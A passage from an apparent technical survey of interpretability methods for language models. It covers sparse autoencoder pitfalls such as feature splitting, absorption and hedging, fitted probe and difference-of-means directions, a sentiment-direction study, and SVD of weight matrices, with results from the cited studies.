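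Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions increased the model's loss from about 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. This check is useful because squared error alone doesn't show whether the SAE has lost information the model uses.

Some latents die early in training, meaning that they stop activating and never recover. About a fifth of the latents were dead in some of the SAEs Bloom trained on early layers. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the read directions of dead latents to match activations that the SAE was rebuilding badly. Gao and colleagues later added a loss term that trains dead latents to rebuild what the active ones miss.

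Nobody has found a single metric that identifies the best settings. Bricken and colleagues looked for one and found nothing satisfactory, although the latents seemed sharper to them with more training data. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the 2023 paper by Hoagy Cunningham and others, reports a smooth trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural number of active latents. The researchers took this as some evidence that no single sparse decomposition is correct.

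Accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that an SAE's directions are right. Mendoza-Smith trained SAEs in which each write direction could use only a few coordinates, chosen at random before training. In Qwen2.5-3B, SAEs with seven coordinates per latent recovered 84% as much of the model's performance as an ordinary SAE did. A direction spread evenly over the model's 2,048 coordinates has a cosine similarity of at most 0.06 with any vector limited to seven of them. So unless the model's features lie close to the coordinate axes, very different directions can reconstruct its activations fairly well.

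### Explanation scores on Pythia-70M

Cunningham and colleagues made the comparison that established SAEs as the standard method for the residual stream. Their SAEs had tied weights, meaning that each latent used the same vector for reading and writing. They expected the two directions to be nearly the same, and tying them halved the memory needed and removed any doubt about which one to interpret, without hurting performance on the residual stream. However, a tied latent can't turn its read direction away from an overlapping feature, so only its bias can keep the overlap from activating it.

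The main dictionary had 1,024 latents, two for each of Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions. For each layer, the researchers took 150 latents and 150 directions from each of four alternatives: single coordinates, random directions, PCA and ICA. They gave each direction a top-and-random simulation score. GPT-4 wrote a label from five passages, and GPT-3.5 used the label to simulate the direction's values on ten others.

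Sparse autoencoder latents had by far the highest average scores in the early layers. Their lead shrank with depth, and by layer 4 they scored the same as ICA directions. In layer 5, the last layer, they scored only slightly higher than the alternatives. Single coordinates did no better than random directions.

Two further tests make it less likely that the early lead came from the scoring method. When the researchers used only random passages, all the scores fell considerably, but the latents still led, especially in the early layers. The researchers also tested whether sparsity gave the latents an unfair advantage, since latents are zero on most tokens while principal components have nonzero scores on nearly all of them. Limiting how many PCA or ICA directions could be active on each token closed only a small part of the gap.

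The decline in later layers is harder to interpret. SAEs may work less well there, but late features may also be more complex, or easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. One latent in layer 5 supports the last explanation. Projecting it through the unembedding gives various closing parentheses, while the text before it activates includes dates, acronyms and phrases. A label based on that text would have to cover all of these.

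The averages also hide a lot of variation. These are the first five latents in the dictionary for layer 1, in an arbitrary order:

| Label written by GPT-4 (shortened) | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number "5", and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
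| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

The two highest scores belong to latents that mostly detect particular characters, and the second doesn't look monosemantic. The legal latent sounds more interesting but scores only 0.19. None of these scores means much on its own, because each depends on only 640 tokens, and van der Ben and colleagues found that single scores are much less stable than averages.

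### The apostrophe latent

Cunningham and colleagues also examined a few latents by hand. The best known, latent 556, was active on apostrophes that come before "s". They found it by giving the model a short text that ended with an apostrophe after the name "Dave" and ranking the latents by their value on that apostrophe. Latent 556 ranked third. The first latent mainly read one of the outlier coordinates, and the second was active on apostrophes after "O", as in "O'Brien".

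Latent 556's strong activations were almost all on apostrophes, while its weaker ones included other punctuation. When the researchers removed its contribution from the residual stream, the next-token logit for "s" fell the most, as expected if the latent helps the model complete "Dave's" or "let's". The text that activates the latent and its effect on the output therefore support the same label.

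For comparison, the researchers looked for the single coordinate that best represented apostrophes, and found coordinate 21. Many of its most extreme values were on apostrophes, but only a tiny fraction of its middling and low values were. It was only the tenth-largest entry in latent 556, and the nine coordinates with larger entries didn't have apostrophes among their top examples. This illustrates well how a feature can be spread over many coordinates, but the researchers were looking for a clear case, so it is weak evidence of how clean a typical latent is.

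### Feature splitting

The same dictionary had at least two other apostrophe latents, one for words like "I'll" and one for words like "don't". A smaller dictionary might have had a single latent for all of them. Researchers call this feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues first described.

Bricken and colleagues studied the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer, rather than its residual stream. Individual neurons were hard to interpret, and one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and found that larger dictionaries often contained more specific versions of the latents in smaller ones. For example, a latent for mathematics might split into one for algebra and another for geometry.

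Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case of splitting in Gemma 2 2B. An SAE for the first layer had separate latents for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", instead of one latent for both. To measure splitting, they trained a classifier on the single best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raised the F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. Splitting was more common when fewer latents were active on each token.

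A split like this does little harm, because both latents are easy to identify and a user can combine them. But it means that the directions an SAE finds depend partly on the size of its dictionary. Two researchers who study the same layer with different dictionaries may get different lists of features and have no obvious way to decide which is right.

### Feature absorption

A more serious problem, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption, occurs when a latent seems to represent a general feature but fails to activate on some of that feature's clearest examples. It affects pairs in which a specific feature, the child, never appears without a more general one, the parent. For example, "the word 'short'" is a child of "starts with S".

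An L1 penalty encourages feature absorption because absorption reduces the sum of the latent values. Let the parent's write direction be p and the child's be c, two orthogonal unit vectors. When both features are present, the activation is p + c. A dictionary with one latent for each feature needs both latents at a value of 1, for a total of 2. With absorption, a merged latent that writes along p + c replaces the child's latent, and the parent's latent is off whenever the child is present. Since p + c has length √2, a merged latent with a unit write direction needs a value of about 1.41.

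| Features present | Penalty with separate latents | Penalty with a merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so they differ only in their L1 penalty, which is lower with the merged latent however small λ is. The encoder can easily implement this. If the parent's latent reads with p − c, its activation is 1 when the parent appears alone and 0 when the child is also present. TopK has no L1 penalty, but it creates the same incentive because the merged solution uses one of the k active latents instead of two. If the child sometimes appeared without its parent, the merged latent would wrongly add p to the reconstruction and increase the squared error.

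Chanin and colleagues confirmed this using artificial data with four known features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) appeared only together with another (the parent), the SAE learned the merged solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. The parent was present 25% of the time and the child 5%, so absorption would reduce the average penalty for the pair from 0.30 to about 0.27.

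The same pattern appeared in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". Latent 1085, which is active on variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its write direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction learned by a linear probe, but it was about five times as active as latent 6510 normally would be, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

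The researchers tested whether the model used this contribution by prompting it for the first letter of "short" and ablating each latent in turn. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the "starts with S" component from its write direction, ablating it had no significant effect. So the model relied on this latent for the word's spelling, which a label like "the word 'short'" would not show.

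They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and some they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes over. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point attention has moved the spelling information to another token. SAEs for smaller models such as Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small very likely have the same problem, because its cause doesn't depend on model size.

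The usual tests of a label can easily miss absorption. Latent 6510 is active on most tokens that start with S, so its top examples fit the label, and a random sample of other text may not include any S tokens on which it is inactive. A better test is to run a complete list of words that should activate the latent. When a general feature matters, it may also help to score tokens with the latent's write direction instead of its read direction. In the two-feature case, the parent's write direction is still p, and tokens with the parent feature score 1 along it whether or not the child is present. In a real model, other features would add some interference.

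### Feature hedging

Making the dictionary smaller should reduce absorption, but it creates a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied SAEs with fewer latents than features. They found that each latent represents one feature and ignores the rest only if the features are independent. If two features are correlated, the latent for one also picks up part of the other.

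The smallest example has a single latent and two orthogonal features of strength 1. Suppose the first feature appears alone on 30% of tokens and together with the second on 10%, while the second never appears alone. If the latent has tied weights, no bias and no penalty, its best direction is the first principal component, calculated without subtracting the mean. That direction mixes in about 0.3 of the second feature for every 1 of the first:

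| Latent's direction | Squared error, first feature only | Squared error, both features | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Mixture | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

A latent whose direction mixes two features has a small error on common tokens, but a much smaller error on rare tokens than a latent that represents only the first feature. Squared error weights large errors heavily, so training leads to the mixture. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help in this case, because the second feature appears only when the latent is already active.

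The sparsity penalty can help when two features often occur together but can also appear alone. Chanin and colleagues found that with a weak penalty the latent still mixed the two, but with a strong one it represented only the first. If the features tend to avoid each other, the latent picks up a negative amount of the second feature, and the penalty doesn't prevent this at all. Bricken and colleagues had expected training on squared error to avoid this kind of mixing, but that seems to be true only of uncorrelated features.

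Absorption and hedging differ in several ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure to use few latents | Squared error |
| Relation between the features | One appears only with the other | Any correlation |
| Latents in the dictionary | One for each feature | One for only one of the features |
| Effect on a latent | Read and write directions change differently | Both change in the same way |
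| Gets worse when the dictionary is | Larger | Smaller |

Measuring hedging in a real model is difficult because nobody knows the true features. So Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, alongside an unchanged copy. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's write direction should move along the new latents' directions. They measured this movement and subtracted the amount expected from random directions. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

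Explanation scores don't seem to reflect this problem. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores in Pythia-70M were about the same for dictionaries of all sizes, even those with fewer latents than dimensions, where hedging should be severe. This makes sense because the scores depend mostly on a latent's strongest activations, which would hardly change if a small amount of another feature were mixed in.

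Matryoshka SAEs were designed to reduce absorption. Their first group of latents has to reconstruct activations without the specialised ones, so a general latent can't stay inactive on some inputs and leave a specialised latent to cover them. But that first group is effectively a very small SAE, which makes hedging worse. Chanin and colleagues balanced the two problems better by changing the weight on each group's loss, but eliminated neither.

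### How many latents should be active

Using the wrong number of active latents can cause mixing even when the dictionary is large enough. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes an experiment with artificial data in which an average of 11 features were present at a time. An SAE with 11 active latents learned the features exactly. With only 5, the SAE combined features that tended to occur together, which affected every latent, especially those for the most common features. With 18, it also learned some mixtures, but many latents were still correct. In a smaller example, reducing the number of active latents from the correct value of 2 to 1.8 was enough to cause mixing.

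This is a problem for readable explanations, because five active latents are easier to understand than fifty. It also suggests, as do the results on absorption, that too many active latents is safer than too few when the right number is unknown. However, Chanin and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, first-letter latents missed many examples when few latents were active and gave many false alarms when a lot of them were. Performance was best at roughly 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, although the best number varied by letter. Most of Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small fall within the first range or slightly above it, but nobody knows the right number for that model.

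### One dictionary for several layers

Training a separate SAE for each layer makes it hard to follow a feature through the model, because latent 500 in one layer is unrelated to latent 500 in the next. Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, one dictionary might work for all of them. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* on several Pythia models and GPT-2 Small, among others. They trained a single TopK SAE on activations from every layer, treating each layer's activations as separate training examples. They adjusted the loss so that later layers, whose activations have larger norms, wouldn't dominate it.

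They expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones. Most latents were active at several layers over 10 million tokens, but usually at only one layer on any given token. A latent's spread across layers for a single token was 1–10% of its spread over all tokens. A latent might detect something at layer 2 in one sentence and at layer 4 in another, without staying active in the layers between.

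One explanation is that the model represents the same information along slightly different directions in successive layers, so a different latent is active in each. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this by first mapping each layer's activations into coordinates closer to the last layer's, but the overall results changed little. In larger models, adjacent layers were more alike and latents were active across more layers, so Pythia-70M may be one of the least suitable models for this approach.

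Lawson and colleagues report that a shared dictionary reconstructs activations about as well as single-layer SAEs of the same design. Training it takes roughly as much compute as training one SAE per layer on the same tokens, so its benefit is easier comparison between layers. With 32 active latents, the shared dictionary for GPT-2 Small increased the model's loss by 0.76, compared with at most about 0.27 for Bloom's separate SAEs. The comparison is uneven because most of Bloom's SAEs had more active latents, but there is little reason to prefer a shared dictionary for labelling the directions in one layer.

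Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, took nearly the opposite approach. They kept a separate SAE for each chosen layer but removed whatever they could predict from the previous chosen layer. If h₁ and h₂ are a token's activations at two chosen layers, they fitted a matrix A and a vector c to predict h₂ from h₁, and trained the second SAE on

r = h₂ − (Ah₁ + c)

Latents for the later layer should then represent what is new there instead of repeating what the earlier dictionary covers. This reduced duplication in Pythia-1.4B. With 80 active latents, the average of each write direction's highest cosine similarity to any other fell from 0.222 to 0.189.

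These SAEs reconstructed less of the activations' variance than ordinary SAEs, but replacing the activations of several layers at once with their reconstructions often harmed the model's predictions less. In Gemma 2 9B, the loss rose by 0.74–1.09 with these SAEs, compared with 1.59–2.37 with ordinary ones. In Pythia-1.4B, where each replacement also altered the input to the later ones, the new SAEs did better with 160 or 320 active latents, but worse with very few. Ordinary SAEs also did better when tested on removing a misleading association from a classifier without damaging the information it needs.

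Poduval and colleagues did not test any model as small as GPT-2 Small or measure how easy the latents were to label. Removing the predictable part may well make late-layer latents easier to tell apart, but a direction that represents only what is new in a layer could miss a feature the model computed earlier and still uses.

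## Directions fitted to labelled examples

PCA, ICA and sparse autoencoders produce directions that someone must then label, but the search can also start from the label. A researcher who wants a direction for legal citations collects texts with and without them, records the activations and computes a direction that separates the two sets. Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, notes that a search that starts from a concept can find only what somebody thought to look for, while one that starts from a direction requires knowing which directions are worth labelling.

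### Two ways to fit a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means. If P is the set of activations with the concept and N the set without it, the direction is

d = (1/|P|) Σ x (over P) − (1/|N|) Σ x (over N)

The alternative is a linear probe, usually a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an activation x has the concept:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and the direction is w scaled to length one.

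The two methods give different directions when the activations vary more along some dimensions than others. If both sets are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ, the ideal probe is w = Σ⁻¹d, where d is the difference of means. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, this divides each entry of d by that coordinate's variance. Suppose d is (1, 1) and the variances are 1 and 4. The probe points along (1, 0.25), about 31 degrees from the difference of means. The means differ equally in both coordinates, but the second coordinate is noisier, so the probe gives it less weight. With equally large sets and a threshold halfway between the means, the probe classifies 71% of examples correctly and the difference of means classifies 67% correctly.

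The probe is a read direction, while the difference of means is closer to a write direction. In the earlier example, a model writes feature A along (1, 0) and feature B along (0.6, 0.8). If B is equally common in both sets, the difference of means for A is (1, 0). If B also causes most of the remaining variation, the probe for A is close to (0.8, −0.6), because it must cancel B. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) applies the same reasoning to sparse autoencoders, citing a 2014 brain-imaging paper by Stefan Haufe and others. It treats a latent's write direction as the better representation of its feature, because a detector's weights depend partly on the noise it must filter out.

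With little data, probes and the difference of means tend to give similar directions. Probes overfit easily on small datasets, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights. If the two sets of labelled examples are the same size, a strong enough penalty moves the probe's direction towards the difference of means.

Both methods also pick up anything else that differs between the sets. If the texts with citations are more formal than the others, the direction will partly measure formality. The usual remedy is to write pairs of texts that differ only in the concept.

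### The sentiment direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) carried out one of the fullest studies of a single fitted direction, using GPT-2 Small and two larger models, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B. They wrote training texts from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", in which the adjective and the verb were either both positive or both negative. They fitted directions to the activations on the adjectives, and kept some adjectives and all the verbs for testing.

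They compared the difference of means and a logistic probe with three other methods. PCA took the first principal component of the adjectives' activations. K-means split the activations into two clusters without using the labels and took the direction from one centre to the other. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) trained a direction so that swapping the score along it between prompts changed the model's answer as much as possible.

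In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the difference of means and the probe had a cosine similarity of 0.99. The least similar pair, DAS and K-means, still reached 0.73, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five methods approximate the same direction. That seems right for this dataset, but the methods all used the same few dozen adjectives, so their agreement can't show that the direction would be the same for other texts. Sentiment was also the main thing that varied, which made it unusually easy for PCA to find.

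The direction carried over to ordinary web text. Tigges and colleagues took the tokens with the highest and lowest 0.1% of scores and had GPT-4 judge their sentiment. The sign of the score matched GPT-4's judgement for 78–89% of these tokens, depending on the method, and the logistic probe did best. Tokens with middling scores were mostly neutral. The score also seems to change as GPT-2 Small processes context. In 27 examples of negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the score of the negated word usually changed sign between layers 1 and 10.

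To test whether models use the direction, they paired positive prompts with negative ones and swapped only the score along the direction, leaving the rest of the activation alone. In Pythia-1.4B, they counted how often this reversed the model's verdict, both on the template and on real reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank:

| Fitting method | Template reviews reversed | Real reviews reversed |
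|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

These results are for the best layer, and the real reviews include only those the model classified correctly. DAS has an advantage because it trains on the effect that the test measures, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it can overfit. But it still outperformed the other methods on real reviews, which it was not trained on. The simpler methods found a direction that affects the model's classification, though on real text it accounts for a fairly small part of the result.

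The causal evidence for GPT-2 Small comes only from the template. Tigges and colleagues identified nine attention heads that are mostly responsible for the model's verdicts on it. Swapping the activations that these heads use at the adjective and verb reversed 97% of verdicts, and swapping only the sentiment score reversed 58%.

The study also found that models store sentiment on words and punctuation that have no sentiment of their own. In GPT-2 Small, some heads copy it to the final "movie" in the template, and later heads read it from there. Pythia-2.8B stores it on commas and full stops. Given a story containing phrases like "John hates parties," the model had to predict how John would feel about a gala. Swapping the phrases but not their commas reduced the gap between the right and wrong answers by 38%, and swapping only the commas reduced it by 37%. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text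 after each phrase, the full stops mattered slightly more than the phrases.

Results were similar on real reviews. Removing the sentiment direction from every token reduced Pythia-2.8B's accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. Replacing the whole activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered it by 19, so the sentiment direction seems to contain nearly everything that commas contribute to this task.

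In a list of top examples, a comma with a high sentiment score looks like a mistake if the reader judges only the token, but the score may accurately reflect the sentiment of the clause before it. The choice of token also matters when fitting a direction, since the model may represent the concept at both the adjective and the comma after it.

It is less clear whether sentiment is a single direction. Tigges and colleagues suspected that it might split into more specific directions. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, a 2026 follow-up, uses pairs of texts that describe the same event with opposite sentiment to examine whether variation around the shared direction reflects how the sentiment is used.

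### Information that a model holds but does not use

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Kearney gives the example of a word's part of speech, which a probe may still read from a late layer after the model has stopped using it. This is especially likely in the residual stream, where information stays until a layer cancels it.

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so that "dog" might always be 1 and "run" always 0. Because the labels are random, a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the gap between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task. If a probe gets 95% on parts of speech but 92% on random labels, its success is weak evidence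 of how the model represents grammar. This check is most important for early layers, which still closely reflect the current token.

Testing on a different kind of text can also reveal that a probe relies on a cue that happens to match the labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT text, in which the AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A single sparse autoencoder latent did quite well on this dataset, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. When the researchers ran an ordinary logistic probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also scored punctuation highest. Held-out examples from the original dataset would not have exposed the problem, because they share the same flaw.

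Neither check replaces an intervention, like the swaps and removals in the sentiment study, together with the same intervention on random directions.

### Fitted directions against autoencoder latents

If an SAE's latents match the model's own features, a probe built from a few of them should need fewer examples and be more robust. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. Most of their results come from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at the last token of each text. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They compared these probes with methods that used the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network.

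Picking the best of many SAE probes after seeing the test results would have overstated their performance. The researchers therefore used validation data to choose a method for each task, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result. With plenty of data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the probes made overall performance very slightly worse. Adding them also gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong or when the test texts came from a different distribution from the training texts.

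A latent for "living room" identified English sentences containing that phrase with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. On French translations, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent doesn't respond to the French phrase.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this did help. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token, and on 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token. That figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole text. The one result in the latents' favour came from a grammar dataset with many wrong labels, where a single latent judged the mislabelled sentences more accurately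 than logistic regression did.

Papers from 2026 are mostly consistent with these findings. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) repeated the comparison on eight text-classification datasets, and SAE latents and raw activations both scored 92.21, though the paper includes a correction to these results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that classification results more favourable to SAEs need not contradict Kantamneni and colleagues, because the studies use different baselines, classifiers and ways of combining tokens.

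*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on detection and on steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its output includes a concept. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE latents, with 500 for each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model wrote 144 training texts per concept, half with the concept and half without. The detection test included hard cases that used related words in a different sense. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero.

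| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best fits the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score comes from their labels. Choosing a latent by its fit to the training texts instead of its label raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. The detection test was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

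The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but steered less than half as well. This would be expected if the probe is a read direction, because adding it to the stream adds a vector that the model doesn't write. The result is also a reason not to treat good detection as evidence of control.

Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They matched SAE latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags users gave posts on Stack Exchange sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. These latents steered about as well as LoRA on several sites, though worse than prompting. The results aren't directly comparable with AxBench's, because AxBench fixed the concepts first, while this method keeps only concepts that have a good latent. The results show that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE will have one for any concept a user wants.

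In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs on different grounds. In all these tests, the researcher names the concept in advance. SAEs should be more useful when the concept is unknown, for example when asking what makes people click on a headline. A fitted direction can't answer that question, because fitting one requires examples already labelled for the concept. Peng and colleagues also point out that an SAE's latents contain less information than the activations they come from, so a probe on the raw activations has an advantage.

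This defence is convincing but limited. These results favour a difference of means over a search through latents when someone already has a label and a few dozen examples, but someone exploring an unfamiliar layer doesn't have that option. The defence doesn't show that the concepts an SAE suggests are real, and one good way to check a suggested concept is to collect examples of it and fit a direction to them. None of these comparisons used a model as small as GPT-2 Small, where both kinds of direction might do better or worse.

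### Breaking a fitted direction into latents

A fitted direction has a label but may still mix several features. Running it through an SAE looks like an easy way to list them. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed why this gives misleading answers. They computed a difference of means for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts in Gemma 2 2B. They then ran it through a public SAE, and did the same with a vector of zeros:

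| Latent | Value for the corrigibility vector | Value for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

These four latents were among the top five for both vectors, so the list provides almost no information about corrigibility. The encoder's biases cause this overlap. All activations in a layer share a large common component. This component gives latent 4888 a strongly negative score, which a large positive bias offsets. Subtracting one average from another removes the common component, but the SAE still adds the bias. Making the vector longer doesn't help, because the longer vector still lacks the common component.

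A second problem is that a difference can be negative. Of the latents active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without corrigibility. The vector should therefore contain negative amounts of these latents, but an SAE can only assign them zero. It may also assign positive values to latents that were rarely active on the prompts. For example, latent 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of latent 3517. The vector's negative amount of latent 14004 therefore appeared as a positive amount of latent 3517, which was rarely active on either set.

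Mayne and colleagues suggest running the two sets of activations through the SAE separately, then subtracting one set of latent values from the other. The SAE then receives only the kind of input it was trained on, and the differences can be negative. But each difference includes the errors of two reconstructions.

Conmy and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, had tried something similar in GPT-2 XL. Their vector for weddings was the difference between the model's activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". A version rebuilt from separate SAE outputs for the two sentences steered worse at medium strengths and slightly better at very low or high ones. A version that kept only the latents obviously related to weddings did clearly worse than the original vector. Adding a few latents from the negative sentence helped a great deal, which fits the finding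 that negative amounts matter.

The researchers had more success with simpler uses of the SAE. For a vector that subtracted "Calm" from "Anger", the latent most active on "Anger" was plainly about anger, and adding that latent alone steered the model better than adding the whole vector. In the wedding vector, two latents represented spaces that the researchers had added to make the prompts equally long. Removing those two directions from the original vector improved its steering and stopped the model from writing double spaces. Most of the latents in this SAE were dead, so a better SAE might have represented the full wedding vector more faithfully.

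## Directions derived from weights and from effects on the output

PCA, ICA, sparse autoencoders and probes start from activations, so they can find only features that occur in the chosen text. They can also return a direction that no later block uses. A model's weights don't depend on the text, and they determine which directions each block can respond to. But weights alone don't show when a direction is active, so researchers still need text to label it and test the label.

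### Singular value decomposition

A weight matrix M turns an input x into the output Mx. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simpler ones:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The v's are unit vectors orthogonal to each other, and so are the u's. The σ's, called singular values, are positive and sorted from largest to smallest. Each term takes the dot product of the input with its v, multiplies the result by σ and adds that much of u to the output. So each term reads along v and writes along u, and computing these vectors requires no text.

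Which of these vectors lie in the residual stream depends on the matrix:

| Matrix | v | u |
|---|---|---|
| First MLP matrix | Read direction | Pattern over the MLP's neurons |
| Second MLP matrix | Pattern over the MLP's neurons | Write direction |
| OV matrix (what an attention head copies) | Read direction | Write direction |
| QK matrix (where an attention head looks) | Read direction for the earlier token | Read direction for the current token |

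SVD has the same weakness as PCA. Suppose a matrix reads along (1, 0) to produce one output and along (0.6, 0.8) to produce another, orthogonal output. If it reads both equally strongly, its first v is (0.89, 0.45), the same mixture PCA gave for two features along those vectors. If it reads the first three times as strongly, the first v is about 3 degrees from (1, 0), but the second v has to be orthogonal to the first, which puts it about 40 degrees from (0.6, 0.8). When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the matrix can rotate their vectors by a large angle.

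### Singular vectors as word lists

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of Conjecture multiplied the singular vectors of GPT-2's weight matrices by the unembedding matrix and read the tokens with the highest values. Many of the lists had an obvious theme. In one attention head in layer 22 of GPT-2 Medium, different vectors gave words about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The first singular vector was usually an exception, giving only very common or very rare tokens. Random matrices produced lists with no theme.

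They then judged the token lists for the first 40 singular vectors of the first MLP matrix in each of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, 960 in total, which took about six hours. A list counted as readable if about 70–80% of its tokens shared a theme, and lists that mixed several themes didn't count. They estimated that about 70–80% of the lists from later layers were readable, while most lists from the first five or so layers made no sense.

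Millidge and Black used GPT-3 to assess whether the first 30 singular vectors of the MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large were interpretable. The share rated interpretable rose from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. The two researchers did not mix in lists from random directions and judge them all blind, so there is no false-positive rate for comparison. GPT-3 tended to produce themes for meaningless lists, and its answers depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. A second prompt that checked each label filtered out some of these false themes but also some sensible labels. The two sets of judgements also disagreed, since the researchers found the largest share of readable vectors in the middle of the ranking, whereas GPT-3's labels gave about the same share throughout.

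For a vector from an MLP block's first matrix, even a readable list of words shows only which output-word vectors it resembles, not what the block does when it reads that direction. The poor results in early layers may be partly due to the unembedding, which is less reliable for interpreting early directions of any kind.

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) pairs each singular vector that detects a pattern in an MLP block with a vector that carries its effect on the output. It reports finding the dominant pathways in GPT-2 models orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a dictionary. SVD is therefore a quick way to start examining a model, but its speed does not show whether its directions are as interpretable as an autoencoder's.

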